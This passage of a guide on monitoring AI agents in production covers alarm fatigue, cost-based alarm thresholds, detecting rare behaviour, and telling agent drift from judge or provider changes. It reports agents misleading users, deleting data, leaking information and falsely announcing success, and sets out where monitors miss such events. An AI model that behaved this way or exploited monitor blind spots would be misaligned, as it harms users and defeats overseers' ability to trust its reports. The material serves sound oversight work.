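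Companies that adopted the method have reported large improvements, such as an 80% cut in the number of alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test. Instead of picking a threshold, they ranked all the alerts, on the assumption that analysts would work down the list until they ran out of time. They scored each alert on five signs of risk:

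- the severity level that the rule's author had assigned
- the number of alerts on the same machine at about the same time
- the number of different rules that had gone off there
- how rare that type of alert was
- how irregular its timing was

The tests used eight sets of labeled alerts. One came from a company's real servers, on which the researchers staged an attack, and the other seven came from simulated networks. The score was the probability that a random true alert would rank above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than putting the alerts in random order.

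| Ranking method | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| All five signs combined | 0.92 |
| Number of different rules, within about an hour | 0.87 |
| Number of alerts, within about a minute | 0.81 |
| Severity level | 0.72 |
| Irregular timing, over about a day | 0.57 |
| Rarity, over about a day | 0.48 |

The researchers tested the combined score on each dataset using weights set on the other seven, so the method wasn't tuned on its own test data. In the dataset where true alerts were rarest, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from the attack. An analyst who read only the top 10% of alerts ranked by the combined score would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts were ranked by severity. Even with the combined score, more than 95% of the alerts the analyst read would have been false alarms.

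The 0.92 also depends on waiting, because the best version scores each alert using others that arrive after it, which can delay the ranking by half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely above the result for severity alone. A center that has to react within minutes would therefore gain much less.

The study measured rankings without testing how analysts would use them. It found that analysts could review far fewer false alerts, which can reasonably be expected to reduce fatigue. But analysts might distrust the ranking and keep reading the alerts at the bottom, so Uetz and colleagues call for user studies.

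A team monitoring agents could prioritize alarms that several metrics trigger at once. But this agreement would be weaker evidence of a real problem than it looks, because an agent's metrics tend to move together. Ranking alarms would also help little if the team gets only five a year.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

The quickest way to stop a false alarm is to exclude whatever caused it from the rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to such exclusions over time, using nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of security detection rules that many organizations use. One of its rules raises an alarm when an important scheduled task is deleted. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program routinely deleted such tasks, so a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts. The change was sensible, but the rule didn't specify when to reconsider it.

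The researchers wrote a program to find changes that added an exclusion without making the rule cover anything new. Among 8,234 changes to the rules' logic, it found 1,642 that added exclusions and 304 that removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer.

An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. About three quarters of removals came in the first year. In one rule, a maintainer excluded everything in the Program Files folder and left a comment asking users to replace that exclusion with the specific programs they ran. It was still there three and a half years later.

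Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against a type of attack as on rules with backups. But only 71 exclusions were on rules without backups, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, but didn't test, that exclusions last because they remove the alarms that would prompt someone to review them. Some exclusions may also last because they are right, since the harmless program they refer to is still in use. Sigma is a shared library, so its history doesn't show what any one security center does with its own copy.

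One of the researchers checked a sample of 120 changes by hand to test the program that identified exclusions. The researcher couldn't decide 27 of the cases, and about 83% of the program's detections among the rest were correct. Errors of that size would change the counts but are unlikely to reverse a ratio of 5.4 to 1.

Agent teams can make equivalent exclusions by muting a metric, leaving out a difficult customer, ignoring Mondays or lowering the threshold. Suppose the example agent's team starts with the Shewhart limit of 77.5%, which takes 44 days on average to detect a lasting fall of 2.5 points. If the team lowers the limit to 76.25% after one false alarm and to 75% after another, the average detection time grows to 161 days and then to about 740. Each change is only half of one day's standard error, so neither is likely to cause much debate.

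The researchers recommend giving each exclusion an expiry or review date. A team can also keep the old rule running in the background and record when it would have gone off, without alerting anyone. That record would give the team evidence at the review that it would have lost by only muting the alarm.

### How far this applies to teams that run agents

No known study has measured alarm fatigue in teams that monitor AI agents. The closest evidence comes from people who run other machine-learning systems. In interviews for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers said that too many false alarms led to fatigue and silenced alerts, which could hide real drops in performance. Some had tried commercial monitoring services but couldn't interpret or act on the statistics.

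*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a research review, concludes that repeated alerts that call for no action reduce trust and sometimes lead teams to ignore or disable monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) links the problem to how teams set thresholds. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, some complained about the work of learning, configuring and managing monitoring tools. These sources report what people say and don't measure how their responses changed.

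There are two large differences between security alerts and alarms on agent metrics, and they pull in opposite directions.

Many security alerts point to something an analyst can inspect, such as a file, a login or a connection, but a drop in an average doesn't. If the example agent scores 80% on a day, 40 sessions have failed instead of the usual 30. An engineer can read all 40, but about 30 of them would probably have failed anyway, and nothing marks the extra ten. They may share an obvious error if a broken tool caused them, but if the agent has become slightly worse at everything, or the day was unlucky, the failures may look like any other day's.

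Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, contrast alerts that can identify a known vulnerability with alerts from anomaly detectors, which may report only that traffic is unusual. For their experiment, they invented an alert whose full text was "Suspicious behaviour". An alarm on an agent's average is closer to an anomaly detector's alert. The experiments in which people couldn't check an alarm are therefore the most relevant, and they suggest that some engineers will investigate every alarm and others will stop investigating them.

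Alarms that are hard to check also distort the team's records. Suppose 62% of a rule's alarms are correct, but the engineers find the cause of only half of the real drifts and log the others as false alarms. The rule will then appear to be correct only 31% of the time, and people may stop trusting it because of the logging error. A separate label for unexplained alarms would prevent this.

The other difference is that agent teams receive far fewer alarms. The worst rule in the first table produces 21 a year, while a security center can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. An agent team with a few well-set detectors is unlikely to become exhausted or fall behind. The 20 daily tests described earlier produce about one false alarm a day, which is few by security standards but enough to interrupt engineers who have other work.

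The students studied by Bliss and colleagues responded to how reliable the alarms were, so having fewer alarms doesn't solve the problem of trust. Axelsson similarly expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms that were usually false, even if they had time to investigate them all.

With so few alarms, early luck also affects whether a team trusts them. If 14% of a rule's alarms are right, there is a 47% chance that the first five will all be false. Those five would arrive over about three months, long enough for a new team to decide the alarm is useless. If 62% of the rule's alarms are right, the chance of five false alarms at the start is below 1%.

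## How do costs and staff time set the threshold?

The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on what each one costs and on how much the correct alarms save. Let q be the probability, given today's evidence, that the agent has really drifted. A response wastes F if nothing has changed. Ignoring real drift loses M, the amount a response would have saved after paying for itself. The expected loss is (1 − q)F for responding and qM for ignoring, so the team should respond when

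q/(1 − q) > F/M.

The left side is the odds that the drift is real. Medical researchers use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he must think a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

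For the example agent, suppose an investigation takes six hours at $100 an hour, so F is $600. A fall from 85% to 80% adds ten failed sessions a day. If each failed session costs $10 and the fall would otherwise last 36 days, the total loss is $3,600. Catching the fall at once saves $3,000 after paying for the investigation, so M is $3,000. F/M is then 0.2, and the team should investigate when the probability of drift is above one in six.

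To turn that into a score, the team also needs the odds that the rate had dropped, as estimated before seeing the score. Suppose the chance of a drop to 80% was one in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. Today's score has to raise those odds to 0.2, so it must be about 20 times as likely at a true rate of 80% as at 85%. Scores of 78% or lower meet that condition.

### One agent, several thresholds

Each response has its own F and M, so each has its own threshold. The dollar figures below are assumptions. The last column shows how often an unchanged agent would trigger the response.

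| Response | Wasted if nothing changed | Saved if drift is real | Respond above this probability | Daily score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on a dashboard | $10 | $500 | 2% | 81.5% | One day in ten |
| Investigation | $600 | $3,000 | 17% | 78% | Two a year |
| Automatic rollback | $6,000 | $3,000 | 67% | 75% | Less than one in 15 years |

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the rule to work by C. K. Chow in the 1950s and concludes that, because a threshold depends on costs, a team must be able to change it when the stakes change. If the agent moves from drafting replies to issuing refunds, M goes up and every threshold in the table should move closer to 85%, even though the noise is the same.

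AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a tiered response, with alarms on an agent's evaluation scores as an early warning and automatic isolation when an anomaly passes a severity threshold. The software saves the agent's state, revokes its credentials and signals dependent workflows to switch to a fallback. More than one person should approve restoring the agent. Isolation within minutes makes sense for an agent that suddenly starts copying customer records, but a 2.5-point decline that took ten days to detect can wait for an engineer to look at it the next morning, because a few more hours hardly matter.

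Automatic responses can easily cost more than they save. With the same symbols, and with d for the share of drift that the rule catches, a rule breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

f = (odds of drift) × d × M/F.

At odds of 1 to 99, a rule that catches 80% of drift breaks even for the example team if it triggers investigations on about 4% of normal days. The earlier rule, which misfired on 5% of normal days, would therefore lose money, but a rule that misfired on 1% would be well worth having.

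*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates a break-even false-alarm rate for monitors that stop and restart a simulated robot arm. Even an ideal detector, which recognized every failing attempt immediately, would break even only if it interrupted no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. One real monitor, tuned for 5% false alarms, did worse than never intervening. However, failures in these simulations wasted only the time until the attempt ran out. If a failure could break something, the break-even rate would be higher, because stopping it early could prevent damage as well as save time.

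Rules that halt an agent mid-task need special care because they may check every step. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check interrupts 40% of healthy tasks when each task involves ten independent checks. The team therefore has to set its false-alarm limit per task. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent healthy tasks. Even then, the limit may not hold on new tasks. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data an agent reads, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave about 19 to 20%.

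A threshold that raises fewer false alarms also misses more real failures. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for calls in which an agent leaks information. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls caught most leaking calls. That false alarm rate is acceptable if a flag only sends the call to a reviewer. Halting the agent requires a stricter threshold, and one set per episode caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak.

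### A budget from staff time

Many teams can't estimate the cost of drift in dollars but know how many staff hours they can spare. Google's *Being On-Call* estimates that finding the cause of an incident, fixing it and writing it up takes six hours on average. It concludes that an engineer can handle at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, and that most shifts should have none. The limit of two is for engineers whose job is to respond to incidents, and it covers real faults as well as false alarms.

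A false alarm needs no repair, but staff need time to rule out a real drop in the average. Reading 40 failed sessions at five minutes each takes more than three hours, before anyone checks the judge or the logs. Six hours per false alarm is a reasonable first guess. The 20 uncorrected daily tests described earlier produce one false alarm a day, so investigating a year of them would take more than a full-time engineer's working year. A team willing to spend 24 hours a year on false alarms can handle four, or one a quarter.

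Google also says that every page to an on-call engineer should require action. A slow detector on daily scores should therefore open a ticket that staff can handle during working hours. Pages are for faults where an hour's delay matters, such as a tool that has stopped working.

### The full design

Suppose the team tracks ten metrics and accepts one false alarm a quarter across all of them. A quarter has 91 days, so each metric can average one false alarm every 910 days. This holds even if the metrics are correlated.

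The earlier CUSUM, with its limit of five standard errors, meets this budget because it goes 931 days between false alarms, according to SAS's table. It detects a 2.5-point fall in the success rate in 10.4 days on average, and about 50 extra sessions fail in that time.

If ten days is too slow, the team can detect the fall sooner by scoring more sessions. Suppose the agent handles 800 sessions a day and the team has been scoring a quarter of them. Scoring all 800 halves the standard error to about 1.26 points, so the same 2.5-point fall becomes a shift of two standard errors, and the same CUSUM detects it in four days.

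At five cents a session, scoring the other 600 sessions each day costs about $11,000 a year. A 2.5-point fall in 800 sessions is 20 extra failures a day, so finding it 6.4 days sooner saves about $1,280 if each failure costs $10. With two such falls a year, the extra scoring pays for itself only if it costs about a cent a session or less, or if each failure costs more than about $40. An agent with only 200 sessions a day has no extra sessions to score, so its operators would have to add runs of a probe suite.

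The team can also give more of the false-alarm budget to the metrics that matter most. If it lowers the limit on the success rate to four standard errors, that metric has a false alarm every 335 days on average and detects the 2.5-point fall in 8.4 days. To stay within the budget, the other nine metrics must each average about 1,120 days between false alarms. Raising their limits to 5.2 standard errors achieves this and delays their alarms by less than half a day.

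The team can use the same running sum for several tiers of response, each with its own limit. With ten metrics, a limit of three standard errors would cause a false dashboard note about every 12 days, a limit of five would cause a needless investigation every quarter, and a limit of six would cause a false alarm about every 255 days. Even that may be too often for an automatic rollback, so the team might allow automatic rollbacks only for the success rate and only soon after a release.

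### When delay costs twice as much

Since the 1950s, factories have set limits by minimizing long-run cost, a method called economic design. The calculation below applies this method to the success rate alone. It assumes that a false alarm costs $600, that the success rate falls by 2.5 points twice a year, and that each day of delay in detecting a drop costs either $50 (five extra failures at $10 each) or $100.

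| Limit, in standard errors | False alarms a year | Days to detect the fall | Yearly cost at $50 a day | Yearly cost at $100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.4 | $2,500 | $3,140 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 8.4 | $1,490 | $2,330 |
| 4.5 | 0.6 | 9.3 | $1,320 | $2,260 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 10.4 | $1,270 | $2,310 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 12.4 | $1,320 | $2,560 |

If each day of delay in detecting the fall costs $50, a limit of about five is cheapest. If it costs $100, the best limit drops only to about 4.5. The team should then accept roughly twice as many false alarms to detect the fall little more than a day sooner.

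A short formula explains why. Each standard error added to the limit makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but costs two more days of delay. The saving and the cost balance when the run length is about

A = F/(2rc),

where r is the number of falls per day and c is the cost of a day's delay. Here that is 600/(2 × (2/365) × 50), or about 1,100 days. Doubling c halves it to about 550.

To find the limit for any other run length, a team can use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives as

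A ≈ (e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1)/(2k²).

Here k is the allowance and h the limit, both in standard errors. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula gives an average of 938 days between false alarms, close to SAS's 931. Replacing k with k − δ gives the average detection delay for a fall of δ standard errors, which is 10.3 days when δ = 1.

These cost figures are approximate. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) found that a standard cost formula from 1986 was wrong by up to 20% for charts that carry evidence forward from earlier samples. The paper recommends simulating the whole cycle of normal operation, decline, alarm and repair, and found 10,000 simulated cycles accurate enough. The table above is also based on a simplifying assumption that the running sum is at zero when the decline begins.

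### Which inputs are guesses

The team has to guess r, the frequency of drift. It also has to guess c, unless it knows what a failed session costs in refunds, staff time or lost customers. Choosing 2.5 points as the drop worth detecting is a judgment about harm.

The answer isn't very sensitive to these guesses. The formula contains only the ratio F/(rc), so drift that is twice as frequent has the same effect as delay that is twice as costly. A team that set its limit at five, then learned that delay cost $100 a day, would pay only about 2% more than the minimum. A limit of three would be a more serious mistake, because it doubles the yearly cost when delay costs $50 a day.

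Errors in the measured inputs have a larger effect. If the team set its limits for a daily variation of 2.5 points instead of the noise budget's 3.9, ten metrics would produce a false alarm about every six days instead of one a quarter. Even with corrected limits, scoring 800 sessions a day would cut the delay in detecting a 2.5-point fall from 23 days to only about 11, rather than four, because servers and tools still shift from day to day.

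Dependence between days is just as harmful. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive values cuts a CUSUM's run length from 200 to 38. A team with a few weeks to work on its threshold should spend them measuring its noise and use rough estimates of the costs.

### Behavior that should almost never happen

Averages are a poor way to monitor deception, destructive actions and other behavior that should almost never occur. Suppose the share of sessions in which an agent misleads a user rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Kaplan calculates that detecting this change with the usual 80% probability takes about 4,000 independent replies from before it and 4,000 from after. The example agent would need 20 days to collect each set, and longer if sessions from the same customer tend to have similar outcomes.

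A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate of an event is π, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to 5% to find the highest rate that is still plausible:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a behavior appears in none of n sessions, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The example agent runs 200 sessions a day, so one day without an incident is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%, and a month without one is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.05%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 sessions without an incident, or five months.

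The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, tells reviewers who find no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report in *Catching One in Five* that their automated pass-or-fail gate for a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 test conversations. By the rule of three, that would put the failure rate at 3% or less, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

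The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't answer or broke a hard-coded rule. The judge's quality scores had no effect on the result. If a check is known to catch a quarter of bad events, the team can multiply the rule's limit by four, but no correction can recover the true rate if the check catches none.

Judges have the opposite problem as well, because they flag sessions in which nothing went wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the standard formula for the rate that an imperfect judge reports:

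reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate,

where FPR is the share of good sessions it wrongly flags and TPR is the share of bad ones it catches. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of sessions and catches 90% of destructive actions, which occur in 0.01% of sessions. In 10,000 sessions there will be about 100 wrong flags and one real event. If the true rate rises tenfold to 0.1%, the reported rate goes from 1.01% to 1.09%. Detecting that change in the flag rate would take roughly 126,000 sessions, or nearly two years of the example agent's traffic.

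### Single events, counts and gaps

An alarm on the judge's flag rate won't work here, but the flags are still useful if a person reads them. The example agent would produce about two flags a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take a little over two hours a week, and the reviewer would find a real event about every two months. Each confirmed event then counts as an alarm, without any averaging or time window.

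Some events can be detected without a judge. For example, a log of database operations shows whether the agent deleted a table, whatever it told the user. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announced success when the task had failed. Judges were poor at spotting these cases, apparently because they relied on the agent's confident closing language. Simple classifiers trained on labeled examples found four to eight times as many as the best judge for the same amount of human review. The paper recommends using these classifiers to choose which sessions to review, and checking the agent's claims directly against the system's state where the stakes are higher.

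Counting events or measuring the gaps between them suits events that a team can tolerate at a low rate, such as rude replies. Suppose reviewers normally confirm one rude reply every 50 days. If the events are independent, the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution, the model used in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*. A rule that raises an alarm when two events are less than 2.5 days apart would then give a false alarm about once in three years. If the rate rose tenfold, to one every five days, the rule would take about 18 days on average to detect the change, by which time three or four more users would have received a rude reply. That delay is short for such sparse data, but it would be far too long if each event were a deleted database.

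Timing the gap to the third or fourth event, instead of the next one, makes the chart more sensitive. Gaps also have an advantage over monthly counts, which restart from zero each month. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, a paper on hospital anesthesia, suggests that charts of the number of cases between failures may reveal a change sooner for this reason.

### Is a flood of false alarms worth it?

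The cost rule strongly supports tolerating false alarms about severe behavior. In the example above, about one flag in 112 is real. At ten minutes per flag and $100 an hour, the team spends about $1,900 on review for each real event. If finding a destructive action early prevents more than $1,900 of damage, the review pays for itself even though 99% of the flags are false. That condition is easy to meet for an agent that can erase a customer's records. Higher stakes would justify still more flags.

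This calculation assumes that reviewers read every flag carefully. Experiments on unreliable alarms give reason to doubt that they stay alert when 99% of what they see is harmless. If tired reviewers recognize only half of the real events the judge flags, the 90% detection rate drops to 45%. A stricter judge that detects only 60% of events, but wrongly flags just 0.1% of sessions, would send them one flag every five days. If they read those flags carefully, the team would catch more real events than with the more sensitive judge.

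The team doesn't have to raise its threshold everywhere, even though the objection is right about people's attention. Some responses need attention only when the agent is about to act. For example, the agent could ask users to confirm every deletion, so a false alarm would delay them only briefly. Users can learn to click through these prompts without reading them, so this works best for actions that are rare in normal use.

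If people have to do the review, the team can set a fixed number of review hours and rank the flags, as Uetz and colleagues did with security alerts. With one hour a week, the example team could read the six most suspicious of its 14 weekly flags. It can also add a few old sessions with known bad behavior. If reviewers miss those, the volume of flags is already making their reviews worse.

### Choosing a threshold, in order

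1. List the events that call for a response even if they happen once. Check for them directly in system logs where possible, and send the rest to a person.
2. For every other metric, decide what an alarm should trigger. Estimate what that response wastes when nothing has changed and what it saves when the drift is real.
3. Measure how much the daily scores vary over a stable period, and freeze the baseline.
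4. Choose the smallest fall worth finding, and set the CUSUM's allowance to half of it.
5. Divide the hours available for false alarms by the hours each one takes, then share the resulting number among the metrics, with more for those that matter most.
6. Look up or simulate the limit that gives each metric its run length, and read off the detection delay. If it is too long, score more sessions, accept more false alarms or settle for finding a larger fall.
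7. Run the rule on stored scores, first unchanged and then with an artificial fall added, before it is allowed to call anyone.
8. Log the cause of every alarm, and revise the costs and the assumed frequency of drift once a year.

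## When the alarm sounds, what has changed?

If the example agent's success rate falls from 85% to 80% and the team has enough data to rule out chance, something has changed, but it may not be the agent. Xie lists six places where drift can start: the incoming prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, users' feedback and the refusal policy. The judge is another, because the team knows the agent's success rate only through the judge's scores. A team that misdiagnoses the change may roll back a healthy version of the agent, or blame the judge and leave a real fault in place.

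Two quick checks rule out most of the possible causes. The team can rerun its probe suite and have the current judge score the results. It can also have the current judge re-score a batch of stored sessions from before the alarm, then compare the new scores with the original ones.

| What changed | Probe suite | Stored sessions, re-scored | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own prompt or scaffold | Falls | Same | Run the suite on the previous version |
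| The model behind the agent | Falls | Same | Run the suite on an older snapshot, or compare the model's outputs on a fixed prompt |
| The judge | Falls | Fall | Compare the judge with human labels |
| The mix of users and tasks | Same | Same | Reweight the live score |
| Servers or tools | Falls if the suite uses them | Same | Split the score by server, tool and hour, and read the error logs |

The table is for alarms with a single cause, but several causes can coincide. If the agent and the judge run on the same provider's model, one update can change both.

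Server faults can be hard to find because they may affect only some sessions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault hit 16% of the example agent's sessions and cut success on those to 55%, the overall rate would fall by about five points. Splitting the score by server would reveal the fault at once, but a team that rents its model usually can't see which server answered.

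### A harder mix of requests

Suppose three quarters of the agent's requests are easy and a quarter are hard, and it succeeds on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Its overall rate is

0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85%.

Then a new customer arrives with difficult work, and the share of hard requests rises to 37.5%. The agent is exactly as good at each kind as before, but its overall rate is now

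0.625 × 95% + 0.375 × 55% = 80%.

To check for this, the team reweights the score. It takes the current success rate in each group and averages them using the groups' shares in the baseline period:

reweighted rate = Σ (baseline share of group) × (current success rate in group).

Here the result is 85%, so the change in mix explains the whole fall. Rolling back the last release won't help, but users still experience ten more failures a day, so the team may want to make the agent better at hard requests.

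A change in the mix of requests can also hide a real decline. If success fell by five points in both groups while the share of easy requests rose to 87.5%, the overall rate would stay at 85%, but the reweighted rate would be 80%. A team can chart both the reweighted rate and the shares all the time. In the first example, hard requests rise from 50 a day to 75, a change of four standard errors that would stand out on the first day, while the success rate falls by only two standard errors.

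Reweighting works only if the team can assign each request to a group before the agent starts on it. If "hard" meant that the session took many steps, a worse agent would take more steps on easy requests, which would then count as hard, and reweighting would hide a real decline. Reweighting also can't correct for requests that get harder within a group. Small groups make the reweighted rate noisy. If only five hard requests arrived in a day, its standard error would be 5.7 points.

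A probe suite's tasks are fixed, so it avoids the grouping problem and works as a control. If the live rate falls by five points while the suite's score holds steady, the requests have probably changed. This holds only if the suite is precise enough to detect a five-point fall. The 200-task suite described earlier needs about three runs before the change and three after to detect such a fall four times in five.

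The suite also has to reach the agent by the same route users do. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared the same kinds of conversation with OpenAI's models through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface that software uses. OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions in the study as a way to test the models in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high through the API for harmful behaviors such as reinforcing a delusion. A suite that calls the model outside the product can miss a change that users notice or report one they never see.

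### A different model under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that model services change. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. When the models were asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

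GPT-4's drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of lost mathematical ability than it looks. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version answered "not prime" almost every time. It had also stopped writing out its steps as the prompt asked, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study measured how much an update can change behavior, not whether behavior changed under a fixed version name.

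Averages also hid some of the changes. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12% of its answers changed. On opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions, compared with 3% and 7% when the researchers ran each version twice. A team can make the same comparison on its probe suite by counting the tasks whose results changed, which may reveal a new model even when the average is steady.

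Kirgis and colleagues report a newer case in which the name did stay the same. They tested the API model gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with existing benchmark results from mid-August. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts, on subjects such as conspiracies and manic ideas. A second model played the user for 20 turns, and a dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded the replies. Harmful behaviors outweighed helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, by about ten to one in August, but the helpful ones outweighed the harmful in October.

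Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the two tests took place in separate projects. But GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same between the two dates, so a change in the grader or the simulated user is an unlikely explanation. According to OpenAI's documentation, the model name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it can change. A team that wants a stable agent should choose a dated snapshot where the provider offers one.

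Even then, the provider can change the software or hardware that runs the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap test for this. It sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several candidate tokens. These numbers vary a little from one request to the next, so the test averages them over a batch of requests and compares the averages with an earlier batch:

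S = average over tokens of |mean log probability now − mean log probability before|.

The test shuffles the two batches together many times and recalculates S each time, to find out whether the original S is larger than chance would produce. In laboratory trials, the test could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The researchers watched 189 public endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. Endpoints served by Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, compared with 1.3 at Azure (based on only two changes) and 0.8 at Chutes. At those rates, a team can expect the system behind its agent to change once or twice a year.

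Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues therefore uses only the output. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can change which one ranks first. Neither test can distinguish a new model from new server software, or a harmful change from a harmless one. But if the success rate and the test result both change on the same day, a change at the provider becomes the leading explanation. The same test can also monitor the judge's endpoint.

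### How an anchor set separates the judge from the agent

Re-scoring stored sessions after an alarm quickly tests whether the judge has changed. If the judge is as consistent as Kaplan's classifier, which repeated its own label 98.5% of the time, the difference between old and new scores on 200 sessions would have a standard error of 0.9 points. A judge that had become five points stricter would be easy to detect. At five cents a session, the check costs $10.

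It has one large gap, because the team runs it only when an alarm goes off. If the agent gets five points worse while the judge becomes five points more lenient, the reported rate stays the same and nobody investigates. Li proposes to monitor the judge continuously, in these steps:

1. Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside a fixed group of items that people have scored. These are the anchors, and neither the items nor the human scores ever change.
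2. The judge scores all the anchors once, which gives its normal gap from the human scores.
3. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth session.
4. An e-process, the running bet described earlier, accumulates evidence that the gap has changed. It is separate from the one that monitors the agent.
5. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and names the cause.

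All scores run from 0 to 1. The gap for one anchor is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2,

which also lies between 0 and 1. The bet that the judge has become stricter works like the earlier bet against the agent, with the normal gap g₀ as the baseline and g as the score. A second bet covers leniency. Suppose the judge used to agree with people on average, so that g₀ is 0.5, and now scores an anchor 0.25 too low. Then g is 0.375, and with λ set to 1 the wealth grows by a factor of 1 + (0.5 − 0.375) = 1.125. In Li's test with five rating criteria, the alarm goes off at 100, which 40 such results in a row would reach. At one anchor every five sessions, that takes the example agent one day.

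Only a change in the judge can move these gaps. Each gap depends on the item, the human score and the judge's current score, and the first two are frozen. The anchors are old answers, so they stay the same even if the agent starts failing half its tasks or users start asking for harder things. "The judge" here includes its prompt, its settings and the servers it runs on.

The same human scores enter both the normal gap and the current one, so they cancel out when the team compares the average gaps. The team could therefore detect a changed judge by comparing the judge's new scores with its old ones, but it needs the human scores to decide whether the new judge is better or worse.

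The final step uses a guard window of W sessions. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within W sessions after the agent's alarm, the verdict is "judge". If the agent's alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't go off within W sessions, the verdict is "system", meaning the agent and everything else that affects its work. The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the agent's scores, which can set off the agent's alarm before there is enough evidence from the anchors to set off theirs.

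When only the agent has changed, the chance of a wrong "judge" verdict stays below a limit the team sets (10% in Li's tests), however long the guard window W is. There is no such limit on the chance of blaming the agent when the judge has changed. That mistake happens whenever the agent's alarm sounds more than W sessions before the anchor alarm, so the team has to re-score anchors often enough to prevent it.

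### Results on real judge changes

Li's main test used 200 anchors and re-scored one at every fifth position. One change was to replace the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the dataset of assistant responses, the method gave the verdict "judge" in all 60 runs. The rate was 97% in the earlier detector comparison, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. On summaries, the method gave that verdict in 50 of 60 runs and no verdict in the other 10.

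Li's method never attributed the change to the agent in these runs, but they were an easy test of attribution. Its monitor for the agent detects only falling scores, and a lenient judge raises scores, so the judge's leniency was very unlikely to register as a change in the agent.

In the harder test, the judge model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15. For assistant responses, with a guard window of 300, the verdict was correctly "judge" in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly "system" in the other ten. These errors rose to 18 with a window of 150 and 29 with a window of 50. For summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, all 120 verdicts were "judge" with a window of 300.

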